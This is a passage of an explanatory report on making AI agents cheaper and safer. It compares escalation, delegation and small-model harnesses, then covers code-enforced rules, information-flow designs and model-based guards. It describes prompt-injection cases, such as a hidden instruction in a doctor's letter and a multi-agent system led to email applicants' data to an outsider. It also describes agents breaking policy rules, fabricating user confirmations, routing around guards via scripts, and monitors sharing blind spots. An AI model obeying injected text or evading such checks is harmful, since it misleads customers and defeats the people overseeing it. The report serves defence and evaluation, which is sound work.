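| GLM 5.1 alone | 12 | $121 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 14 | $954 |

GLM called the adviser 0.83 times per task on average, usually while checking its own work. After receiving advice, GLM did more work itself, so the expensive adviser mostly guided GLM and wrote little.

GLM with the adviser clearly cost 61% less than Opus, but it may not have done better work. Fireworks AI estimates that rerunning the same configuration gives a standard error of about 2.5 tasks in 100. The difference between two configurations therefore has a standard error of about 3.5 tasks, so a lead of four over Opus could easily be luck. For the same reason, GLM alone may be as good as Opus on this work, at an eighth of the cost. If the adviser's six extra passes weren't luck, each cost about $41, and few lawyers would charge less than that to finish a failed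 task. But 82 of the 100 tasks still failed, and paying lawyers to repair them would probably cost far more than running any of the models.

Fireworks AI later ran newer models on three benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.8 reviewing the work once before the cheaper model finished. Opus could read the work but not edit it, and was instructed to distrust the cheaper model's account and check the actual changes. On a set of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 76% alone and 80% with the review. Opus working alone did about as well, but cost $6.61 per task, compared with $3.50 for the two models together.

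Fireworks also had GLM-5.2 review its own work. Its score on the command-line tasks fell to 72%. On a set of software bugs it scored 58%, compared with 59% with no review and 66% with Opus as reviewer. Each benchmark had only 60 to 100 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. But the results suggest that the reviewer's strength matters and that self-review is not enough. In both tests, Opus had no reviewer when it did the tasks itself, so the results don't show how the cheaper model compares with a frontier model that has the same support.

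### Delegating the legwork

Under escalation, the cheaper model must be able to attempt the whole task, and very small models often can't. Delegation gives these models only narrow pieces of the task. Gu and Lin (2026) ran the most detailed recent test of delegation in *Delegent*, a harness they built on Claude Code and described in November.

When Delegent receives a coding task, the lead model writes a short brief describing the information it needs, such as where the code behind a bug is and how it works. The harness then starts a subagent on a cheaper model with an empty transcript. The subagent searches the code, reads files, runs tests and sends back a report of no more than 150 words. Only this report enters the lead model's transcript. The lead model checks any fact that its fix depends on, edits the code itself and submits the result.

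This saves money because the harness resends the lead model's whole transcript at every step. Gu and Lin used GPT-6.1 Sol as the lead model. They treat it as a frontier model, although OpenAI also sells the more expensive Astra. The cheaper models they tried were Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a workstation's graphics card (GPU), and MiniCPM5-2B, which has two billion parameters and runs on a laptop.

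The hardest test was 50 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering jobs. Sol alone solved 29, at $2.11 per task. With Qwen handling the routine work, Sol again solved 29, and the charge for Sol fell to $0.70 per task, or 33% of the original. A company that rented Qwen instead of running it on its own hardware would pay $0.81 per task in total, or 38%. With MiniCPM, Sol solved 30 tasks at 34% of the original cost.

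Neither cheaper model could have replaced Sol. Working alone on 30 DeepSWE tasks, Qwen solved five and MiniCPM solved none. As a subagent, MiniCPM needed more steps than Qwen, but the lead model wrote the solution whichever one it used.

Fifty tasks are too few to rule out that Sol solves several fewer tasks with Qwen than alone. The three coding benchmarks combined give better evidence, since Sol solved 138 of 175 tasks both alone and with Qwen. On 694 search questions, Sol answered 663 correctly both ways, and using Qwen cost 41% as much as using Sol alone.

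### How much of the saving came from the instruction

Delegent also gives the lead model a short instruction. It explains that every step rereads the whole conversation, and tells the lead model to delegate investigation and testing but to change the code itself. Gu and Lin ran the DeepSWE tasks with and without it:

| Lead model and subagents | Instruction | Solved, of 50 | Charge for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
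| Sol with Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| Sol with Qwen | No | 28 | 55% |
| Sol with MiniCPM | No | 22 | 51% |
| Sol with Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| Sol with Qwen | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| Sol with MiniCPM | Yes | 30 | 34% |

Switching to the two-billion-parameter model lost seven tasks without the instruction but none with it. The instruction, which is only a few sentences long, also cut the cost by 40% when every subagent still ran on Sol. That was about three fifths of the total saving, and the cheaper model accounted for the rest.

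A company should therefore compare Delegent with both Sol working as usual and Sol under the same instruction. Sol under that instruction solved 34 tasks at about $1.27 per task (60% of $2.11), which is $0.46 more than Sol with a rented Qwen. If the five extra solved tasks reflect a real advantage, each adds only about $4.60 to the model bill, and a person would charge far more to finish a long engineering job. The option with the lower model bill would then cost more overall. But a difference of five tasks in 50 could also be luck, and Gu and Lin draw no conclusion from it. A company could settle the question by testing a larger sample of its own tasks.

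Delegation saves a larger share of the cost on longer tasks. On coding tasks that Sol could finish in fewer than 25 model calls, delegation typically cost about 60% as much as having Sol work alone, and on 11% of those tasks it cost more. On tasks that needed more than 200 calls, delegation cost about a quarter as much, and it never cost more.

Delegation is also slower. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes instead of 25, and short tasks took about twice as long, though the slowdown depends on the hardware that runs the cheaper model. The savings also depend on the lead model. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it acts and does less routine work itself, so delegation cut its cost only to 69% of the original.

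### What a harness built for small models changes

Some companies can't use a frontier model, perhaps because they aren't allowed to send their documents outside the company. Their main option is to improve the harness. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness built for models of one to nine billion parameters. Models this small often stop before the work is done or repeat the same action until time runs out.

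Mingbird's main feature is that it checks the model's work before accepting that a task is finished. The harness checks whether the model has done any work, whether the files it describes exist, whether its plan is complete and whether any available tests pass. If a check fails, the harness keeps the task open and sends the model instructions for what to do next. It also counts repeated actions, first warning the model and then disabling the tool it keeps calling.

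Wang and Huang compared Mingbird with three other open-source harnesses on 18 tasks of their own, such as cleaning data and fixing bugs, and scored the resulting files from 0 to 1. With a two-billion-parameter model, Mingbird averaged 0.821, compared with 0.271 for the best alternative. Under the other harnesses, the model usually stopped before making a serious attempt. It ran for less than two minutes in 53 of 54 runs, although it had at least 90 minutes.

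To find out how much the completion checks contributed, Wang and Huang switched off five of the six on a separate set of 18 tasks. The average score fell from 0.861 to 0.710. They then added a sentence to every task telling the model to verify its files before finishing, but this did not narrow the gap between Mingbird and the other harnesses. For a model of this size, checks enforced by the harness seem to help much more than asking the model to be careful.

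The gain was smaller on an outside benchmark. Wang and Huang ran a four-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, the test of customer-service agents that includes the simulated airline. Mingbird and the benchmark's own simple agent both scored 0.740 on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks, Mingbird scored 0.763 and the simple agent 0.675, but the difference across both domains combined could be due to chance. Mingbird's large lead may therefore depend on tasks that produce files a program can inspect.

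New versions of a harness can also make results worse. With the two-billion-parameter model, a later version of Mingbird scored 0.126 lower than the earlier one on nine of the original tasks. In one run with a larger model, the agent alternated between two instruction files until it reached its step limit, because the loop detector only checked for consecutive identical actions.

*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that rewrites instructions for small models by shortening them, splitting long sentences and turning paragraphs into bullet points. It also estimates how hard each task is and breaks hard ones into parts. On 13 benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 34.3% with no harness and 47.4% with EffGen. With three popular general-purpose harnesses designed around large models, it averaged less than with no harness, in one case 27.8%.

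Rewriting the instructions mattered most for the small model. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 11.2 points, while a 32-billion-parameter model lost 2.4. On a benchmark of factual questions, giving the small model only a search tool raised its score from 4% to 8%. The full harness, which also helped it write queries and read the results, raised it to 40%.

The EffGen harness made small models more useful without bringing them much closer to large ones. Compared with using no harness, it added 13.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 12.7 at 32 billion. Srivastava and colleagues say that small models gain more, but they base this on EffGen's lead over the best alternative, which shrinks from 13.2 points to 6.0 between those sizes. A seven-billion-parameter model with EffGen scored 63.1%, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 58.3% without it and 71.0% with it.

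### Which method suits which work

Retrying works well when a program can check the output almost completely and the company can discard a bad result without harm, as with code that has thorough tests or invoice data whose totals must add up. It works poorly for the airline's refund chat because no automatic test can fully judge the reply, and a second attempt does not undo a cancellation the harness has already carried out.

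Escalation is better than delegation for airline requests, because there are many of them and most are short and easy. The harness may not need a confidence score to decide when to escalate. It could send every booking with a flown leg to the stronger model, including those the cheaper model would get confidently wrong. Delegation is more promising for a long job with a lot of searching, reading and testing, as long as the lead model can verify the reports it gets back without much work. It would help little with a chat that takes a few steps.

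In most of these results, costs fell sharply without a loss of quality only when a stronger model stayed involved. Delegent cut costs by about two thirds, but its lead model made every important decision and its cheapest subagent solved nothing by itself. About two thirds of what Harvey's agent spent was on top of the cost of GLM alone, and it went largely to Opus's advice.

Full replacement can save even more when the cheaper model is already nearly as good at the job, as GPT-6.1 Sol was on everyday assistant tasks and GLM 5.1 may have been on legal ones. Training can sometimes bring a model to that point. Fireworks AI trained another open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, on successful examples of the legal work for $84 in total, and its passes rose from 11 to 15 in 100. That gain is small enough that it could be luck, so a company considering this would need to test the trained model on many more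 tasks of its own.

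## Enforcing rules in program code

Retrying, escalation and delegation help a cheaper model finish more work, but it can still cancel the wrong booking. Program code can prevent some of these mistakes whichever model is running, because the harness carries out every action and can block those that break a rule. The code can only enforce rules stated precisely enough for a program to check.

### From "be safe" to a rule that code can check

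An airline might begin by telling its agent to be careful with refunds. No program can check that, because the instruction doesn't define "careful". Telling the agent to refund only what the airline owes is a little better, but a program would still need to know what the airline owes. The rule against cancelling a partly flown trip is easier, because the booking record settles it. In the harness, the rule might look like this:

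```
before cancel_booking(booking_id):
    record = look up booking_id in the airline's database
    if there is no record:                      block
    if any flight in record has status "flown": block, and tell the agent why
    otherwise:                                  allow
```

The rule specifies the action it controls, the fact it depends on and the source of that fact. Here the source is the airline's database, not the model or the customer. If the record is missing, the code blocks the cancellation. Engineers call this failing closed.

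Few tests of AI agents contain rules this precise. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety and found that 61% gave the agent no safety rules. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven benchmarks had verifiable rules, and the remaining five gave too little information to classify.

Some benchmarks can't be turned into rules, even in hindsight. In one test of sales assistants, the agent should refuse on privacy grounds to judge whether a potential customer is worth pursuing, but should answer an almost identical question in another task. A company whose agent scores well on such a benchmark still has to write its own rules.

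### Six kinds of rule-based guard

Hong and colleagues describe six kinds of guard. The first is named after application programming interfaces (APIs), which an agent's tools use to reach the company's systems.

| Guard | What the code does | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Checks the details of a tool call before running it | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to this customer |
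| Schema constraint | Rejects output in the wrong format | Accept only a valid call to an airline tool or a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Requires actions to happen in a certain order | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Limits where data can go | Keep other passengers' details away from the agent |
| User confirmation | Asks the user directly, without relying on the model | Show the customer a confirmation button before cancelling |
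| Response template | Replaces the model's wording with fixed text | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |

If the model asks the customer for confirmation and then reports the answer, it can report a yes that the customer never gave. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that ties each confirmation to the exact action and details that the customer saw. The guard accepts each confirmation only once, so agreeing to one cancellation does not authorise another.

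Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements to find out how many these guards could enforce. Of these, 51 came from τ²-bench, 18 came from a test of in-car voice assistants, and 57 were for an assistant that handles medical records. Code could enforce 93 of them, or 74%. Simple checks, mostly API validation, were enough for 95% of those 93. Only five requirements, all medical, needed temporal logic or information flow.

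The medical requirements are weaker evidence than the others because AI models wrote them for the study. They also lowered the overall percentage, since code could enforce 60% of them, compared with 86% of the requirements that came with the other two benchmarks.

### What code could not enforce

The requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups:

- how the agent should talk, such as keeping a neutral tone;
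- not making things up, such as giving customers only information that came from them or from the agent's tools;
- following a procedure, such as asking for a customer's details before asking about the trip;
- common sense, such as offering compensation only to customers who explicitly ask for it.

Code can enforce the order of tool calls, but it can't easily detect which questions the agent has already asked in conversation. It also can't reliably recognise a request for compensation, because a customer might phrase it in hundreds of ways.

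A company can sometimes rewrite such a rule so that code can enforce it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That would stop the agent from offering money unprompted, but a customer who wrote "I think you owe me something for this" would get nothing. The airline has to decide whether the certainty is worth annoying some customers. It could also leave the rule to a model-based guard, which would recognize more phrasings but make some mistakes.

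False statements are a serious gap because an agent can do harm without calling a tool. Air Canada, for instance, had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, attacks that worked through the agent's written reply succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with a guard and 41.0% without one.

### The same guards around two models

Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without guards. For the airline, they used 50 tasks from τ²-bench, including some in which the simulated customer asked for something the rules prohibited.

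| Model | Guards | Runs that broke an enforceable rule | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0% | 70% |

Suppose an airline uses GPT-5 without guards and is considering switching to GPT-4o with guards. GPT-4o with guards is safer on the rules written into the code, but it completes only 48% of tasks instead of 68%, and the airline has to handle the unfinished tasks some other way.

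With guards on both models, neither can break the encoded rules, and GPT-5's task completion rate is 22 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, compared with 32 points higher without guards. The guards therefore eliminated the difference in violations of those rules but only about a third of the difference in task completion. That third is uncertain because GPT-4o's improvement was six tasks out of 50 and could be due to chance. With both models guarded, GPT-5 would have the lower total cost if paying a person to complete a task the model failed to complete cost more than about 4.5 times GPT-5's extra cost per task.

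The violation rates for unguarded agents are approximate. In those runs, the researchers used the guards only to record violations. Some checks needed an extra detail, such as the customer's ID, and the researchers counted a run as unsafe if the agent couldn't supply it. Some of the 52% may therefore be runs that nobody could confirm as safe. For GPT-5, another 10% of runs had an unknown result, so its true rate could be as high as 30%.

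Hong and colleagues inferred the zeros for the guarded runs rather than counting violations, because code that rejects every forbidden call makes those violations impossible. The guarantee covers the 42 τ²-bench requirements that code could enforce, not the other nine. A guarded GPT-4o could still invent a baggage allowance or promise a refund that never arrives, so its remaining failure rate is unknown.

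Without guards, GPT-5 also broke rules on the other two benchmarks, in 21% of runs as a car assistant and 23% as a medical assistant with specific tools. When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical assistant, the rate rose to 62%, and to 78% if the assistant had only general-purpose tools. Across all the unguarded tests, the rate ranged from 20% to 78%.

With guards, completion rose from 59% to 72% on the car tasks and from 59% to 67% on the medical tasks, and neither gain is likely to be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the error messages may explain the gains. When a guard blocks an action, the agent gets a message identifying the broken rule and can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

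### Smaller models behind the same rules

GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now old, and neither was small. Sankar and colleagues tested five open-weight Qwen models, the smallest with 0.8 billion parameters, on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. They wrote 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The guard allows a tool call only if some rule permits it, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies and every check runs without an error.

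Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that went through and changed a record. With it they made none, but the guard did not make the five models equally useful:

| Parameters | Tasks completed without the guard | Tasks completed with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 48.9% | 45.3% |
| 2 billion | 68.3% | 72.7% |
| 4 billion | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| 9 billion | 84.9% | 83.1% |
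| 27 billion | 77.7% | 71.2% |

With the same rules enforced in code, a company would have to finish more than half of the tasks by hand if it used the smallest model, and about one in six if it used the nine-billion-parameter model.

In these guarded runs, each refusal message included the rule the agent had broken and a hint. Average completion across the five models was 70.9%, compared with 72.7% without a guard, a difference that could be chance. With only a notice that the call had not gone through, completion fell to 68.9%, a significant drop from the unguarded runs. The two-billion-parameter model benefited most from the explanations. Its blocked calls fell from 271 to 144, partly because it stopped repeating the same request. Explaining a refusal costs almost nothing, so companies should do it even though the small gain over a bare refusal could be chance.

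In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report larger reductions in violations from a guard built by their own company. They looked at calls that change a record, such as bookings and cancellations. On the airline tasks, an unguarded Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters broke a rule in 66.3% of these calls, and the guard cut that to 2.6%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate fell from 86.9% to 7.1%. The guarded rates aren't zero because Yu and colleagues checked the calls against a separate set of hand-written rules, which included some that the guard lacked.

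Llama's completion rate also doubled, from 22.8% to 46.8%, but this is less impressive than it looks because at least 89 of the guarded agent's 117 successes involved no change to any record. It changed a record only 28 times in 250 runs. The right outcome on many of these airline tasks is evidently to leave the booking alone, so a guard that stops a weak agent from acting will raise its score. This may also account for some of GPT-4o's improvement.

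Retail is a better test of whether guards hinder an agent, because the guarded Gemma agent made nearly as many changes there as the unguarded one. The guarded agent completed 50.2% of tasks, compared with 52.4% for the unguarded one, a difference that could be due to chance.

One rule can be enough to prevent a particular danger. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), the harness rejected any change to a record until the agent had verified the customer. With this rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro took no unauthorised actions in 96 runs, at about two cents per task, although it completed only 49% of the tasks. An earlier version, which restricted tools according to the stage the conversation seemed to have reached, did not give the same guarantee, so the rule has to check the action itself.

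### When the rules are wrong

A program enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn each written policy into candidate rules, then checked the candidates automatically. They had to repair or reject 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones because the rules couldn't work. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything, but it blocked the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have helped anyone. A frontier model also produced faulty rules, so a company that pays for a better model to write them still has to check them.

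Other bad rules are valid code but block ordinary work. To find them, Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations from the unguarded agent and counted how often each rule would have blocked a call in a successful run. During development, one rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 calls to a particular tool in successful runs. Any company with a few weeks of transcripts can run the same test before turning its rules on.

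Sankar and colleagues proved that their program's decisions always match the rules in Lean, but the proof can't show that those rules capture everything in the airline's policy. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) similarly limits what "certified" means. A certificate in that paper holds only relative to fixed tests of what counts as a violation, or as a limit on risk under stated statistical assumptions, so it never means that an agent is safe in every sense.

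Strict rules can also prevent attacks by blocking actions that ordinary tasks require. In a separate test of resistance to attacks, Sankar and colleagues let agents read customers' records but not change anything. The success rate of attacks in which the user gave the malicious instruction fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required a change, completion stayed at about 75%. A read-only rule therefore suits an agent that answers questions but not one that books flights.

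### Why narrow agents suit this method

An airline's booking agent has perhaps a dozen tools, and the airline can list what each one may do. But a general-purpose assistant can browse the web, edit files and run commands, so nobody can list everything it might do wrong. In Hong and colleagues' review, five benchmarks stated verifiable rules for the whole agent and not just for individual tasks, and all five were for narrow agents.

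Giving a model narrower tools reduces rule-breaking even without guards. On the ordinary medical tasks, GPT-5 broke rules in 39% of runs when it could send any request to the records system, and in 23% when it had eight specific tools instead.

General-purpose agents can also get around a guard without meaning to. A rule might block an agent from saving unfinished code to a shared project, but the agent can write and run a script that saves it anyway. The guard checks only the request to run the script. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that moves the check into the computer's operating system, where it can monitor what the script does, though someone still has to state the rule. On a test of coding rules, the system resolved two to three times as many violations as the alternatives, while slowing agents by 1.9%.

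### Tracking where information came from

Attackers can use prompt injection to ask for almost anything, so it is hard to write a separate rule for each attack. Rules about the source of information cover many attacks at once. Yu and colleagues gave a simulated banking assistant three rules, including one that allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero across nine kinds of attack, although in 8 of 288 runs the agent sent the money to a familiar but wrong account.

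The payment rule also blocked a legitimate request to pay a bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill and the program could not distinguish a real bill from a forged one. With the guards in place, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8% in banking, and by as much as 76 percentage points in other settings.

Information-flow designs generalize this idea by tracking where each piece of data came from and restricting what it can influence. CaMeL, introduced in 2025, does this with two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

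Suppose an airline employee asks an agent to read a doctor's letter, record the treatment date in the customer's file and notify the claims team. A planning model receives the employee's request but not the letter, and writes a short program with those steps. When the program needs the date, it passes the letter to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The program stores the answer in a variable that the planning model never reads. The software that runs the program records the source of every value and can check security rules before each tool call.

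An instruction hidden in the letter toAI-driven refund handling now fails if it asks for a refund to a different card, because the program contains no refund step and text in the letter can't add one. An attacker can still use the letter to make the quarantined model return the wrong date. If the program does different things for different dates, the attacker can influence which steps run, but only among those the planning model wrote. Additional rules can limit where the data goes.

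The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model resists manipulation, so in principle a cheap model gets the same protection as a frontier one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the design treats the model as a black box, so a company can use the design with a model it can't retrain. But these designs normally trust the user. In the refund chat the user is the customer, so the airline would still need ordinary rules to guard against dishonest customers.

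Microsoft's FIDES is more flexible. It attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for whether the agent can trust it and one for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Anything derived from several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels. If one file is open to Ana and Ben and another to Ben and Carla, only Ben may read a summary of both.

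FIDES hides untrusted data from the planning model unless the model requests it. Once the model has read the data, the harness treats everything the model does next as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments. To avoid this, the planning model can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the data, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A company may choose to let the agent act on that answer, because an attacker can do little by controlling a yes or no.

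The guarantee covers direct movement of data, but an attacker who can see which tools the agent uses might still infer something from those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because preventing it would block too much useful work.

They tested GPT-4o in four simulated settings, first without attacks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
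|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Under attack, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, and none succeeded against either design with them. The checks provided the security but made the agents less useful. Hiding the data restored some of that usefulness, except in travel tasks, where GPT-4o often had trouble using the hidden variables. When the researchers replaced it with o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

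CaMeL's effect on task completion varies with the model in the same way. Yu and colleagues report that it reduced completion by between 3 and 32 percentage points in its original tests. On the shopping, coding-platform and everyday tasks in *AgentDyn* (2026), agents using CaMeL completed no tasks with any of four models, and no attacks succeeded. These tasks probably require an agent to change its plan after reading something, which CaMeL is built to prevent.

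Newer models make these designs more practical. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapted FIDES to agents that use a web browser and tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. To make the attacks as severe as possible, the tests let the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. No attack succeeded against any model. Depending on the model, the agents completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks.

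Each successful task needed an average of 1.84 human approvals, and the test assumed the person always made the right decision. At a dollar per approval, that would add $1.84 to the cost of each successful task. SPIDES also needs websites to label which parts of their pages are trustworthy, so a company could use it on its own sites sooner than on the open web.

Long tasks make information-flow control harder. Each time an agent handles sensitive data, the restrictions on that data spread to whatever the agent produces next, and they can eventually block most of its work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without running any language models. Dividing the work among more agents slowed the spread, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them, but neither stopped it, so a company also needs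 a safe way to lift restrictions. Adding agents can also create many more connections to monitor.

Using several agents can break CaMeL's guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that all used CaMeL. The first read job applications from a database, the second summarised them and the third sent the summary to a colleague. The third agent received an instruction hidden in the database as part of its orders, so it trusted the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The same could happen when a lead model copies text from a customer's file into its instructions to a cheaper subagent.

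The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models. A company that uses a cheaper model should therefore expect to lose more completed tasks for the same protection.

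## Adding a second model as a check

A second language model can often tell whether a customer has asked for compensation, or whether a reply promises a refund that will never arrive, which program code can't do reliably. To use the model as a guard, the harness sends it the material to check, the relevant policy and a request for a verdict, such as allow, block or ask a person, and then acts on the verdict. The guard can cover cases that nobody listed in advance, but it is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

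### Four places to put a guard

An input guard reads the customer's message before the agent does. It can block an obvious manipulation attempt with one short reading. But it has no information about the booking, so a polite request to cancel a partly flown trip looks harmless.

A guard before a tool call reads the agent's proposed action and the conversation so far. In the refund chat, it could detect that the agent is about to cancel even though the record shows a flown leg. This check is the last chance to prevent the cancellation, but it is expensive because a task can include many tool calls and the guard may reread the whole transcript for each one.

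A guard on tool results checks what a tool returns before the agent sees it. It might catch the instruction hidden in the doctor's letter, unless the instruction also misleads the guard. A guard on the final output checks the reply before the customer sees it, so it can stop an invented baggage allowance but can't undo a cancellation the agent has already made.

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) measures what input and output checks contribute. It adds pattern rules, a small model that detects attacks, and several checks on the reply to Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, and tests the system on 400 harmful requests.

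| Checks around the model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 15.75% |
| Output only | 6.75% |
| Input only | 0.25% |
| Input and output | 0.25% |

On this test the output checks added nothing to the input checks. The full system took 0.3 seconds per request, compared with 2.5 for the model alone, because most harmful requests never reached the model. But the test used single questions to a chatbot without tools, and the harm was usually visible in the question. An airline can't expect an input check to work as well when the harm depends on what the booking record contains.

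The harness also has to enforce the verdict. In another test, Zhou and colleagues recorded the input check's rejections but let the requests continue. The share of harmful requests that the system stopped fell from 81.5% to 54%.

### What misses and false alarms cost

Let $h$ be the share of actions that are harmful, $m$ the share of harmful actions that the guard misses, and $f$ the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Then a share $hm$ of all actions are harmful and get through, and a share $(1-h)f$ are harmless and get blocked.

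If 5% of the agent's actions are harmful and the guard misses 10% of those, 0.5% of all actions are harmful and get through. But the 10% figure probably comes from a general test set, and the company needs to know how often the guard misses its own agent's mistakes. If the guard misses 40% of those, the share that gets through rises to 2%. Over a task with ten actions, the chance of at least one harmful action getting through then rises from about 5% to 18%, if the errors are independent.

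If each harmful action is a wrongful $340 refund, the extra 1.5 percentage points cost an average of $5.10 per action. Replacing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.2 Sol saved only 22.5 cents per chat, so the cost of misestimating $m$ can easily exceed the saving.

False alarms add a cost too. A guard that misses 10% of harmful actions and blocks 5% of harmless ones catches 4.5 harmful actions in every 100 and blocks 4.75 harmless ones. If an employee reviews every alarm, more than half of that work goes on false alarms. Let $L$ be the loss from a harmful action, $R$ the cost of reviewing an alarm and $g$ the cost of one check. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the guard is worth having when

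$$h(1-m)L > \big[h(1-m) + (1-h)f\big]R + g.$$

If reviews cost $1 and $g$ is negligible, the guard saves money when a harmful action costs more than about $2.06. If only 0.5% of actions are harmful, the threshold rises to about $12, because there are 11 false alarms for every correct one. A company with a fairly reliable agent should therefore reserve the guard for actions that could do serious damage.

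SAFESHIELD shows how quickly false alarms add up. On a set of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, the model alone refused 69% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones. With SAFESHIELD, those figures rose to 88% and 10.5%. At those rates, if 5% of an airline's requests were harmful, the checks would refuse about nine more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one they stopped.

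### Whether the two models make the same mistakes

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether different checks miss the same harmful actions. Four language models and a program with 174 pattern rules each judged 1,119 proposed agent actions, such as commands to a server. Of these actions, 560 should have been blocked.

Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, a small and a large model from Anthropic, each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, they would both have missed the same 1.1% of harmful actions, but they both missed the same 5.2%. When one model missed a harmful action, the other also missed it about half the time, which is worse than the 40% in the example.

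The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, slightly more than either model. But together the rules and Opus missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Opus missed about 9% of the actions that the rules missed, so it did as well on those as on the rest.

Yang tested models as judges, not as agents. The result applies to agents only if a model that misses the danger in an action when judging it would also miss it when proposing it. That seems likely, but a company should still test its guard on mistakes its own agent has made.

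Using a guard model from another company may not help much. Yang's measure of independence is about 1 when two checks always fail together and 2 when they fail independently. Pairs of Anthropic models scored 1.22 to 1.32, and pairs that included a DeepSeek model scored 1.26 to 1.34. A model paired with the rules scored 1.86 to 2.09.

The rules did much worse on work they were not written for, missing 53% of the harmful actions in a set that mostly involved cloud services and software infrastructure. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapt to the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

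Models also share errors in larger studies of exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

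Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. When a frontier model checks a cheaper model from the same company, the share of answers it approves will therefore probably overstate the cheaper model's accuracy.

Adding more models often helps little, as Iyengar found with AI judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small test in which GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were all wrong on 6 of 46 hard science questions, so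 agreement between models from different companies doesn't prove an answer is correct.

Some of this overlap may come from cases that are hard for any model. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the excess shared misses to difficulty, depending on how difficulty is measured. Whatever the cause, the remedy for a deployer is to write rules for whatever code can decide and use the second model for the rest.

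### A small specialist or a frontier model as guard

Training can make a small model a good guard. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 7,000 synthetic examples. Many came in groups that began the same way, then split into a safe and an unsafe continuation, so the guard had to judge the action and could not just distrust certain tools.

On benchmarks of complete agent runs, StepGuard and GPT-5.4 were both right 83.0% of the time. On single actions, StepGuard was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.4. Stronger models have become available since GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, but a company can run a model of StepGuard's size on its own hardware.

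Zheng and colleagues then used it to check every tool call by an agent built on an open-weight Qwen model. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user.

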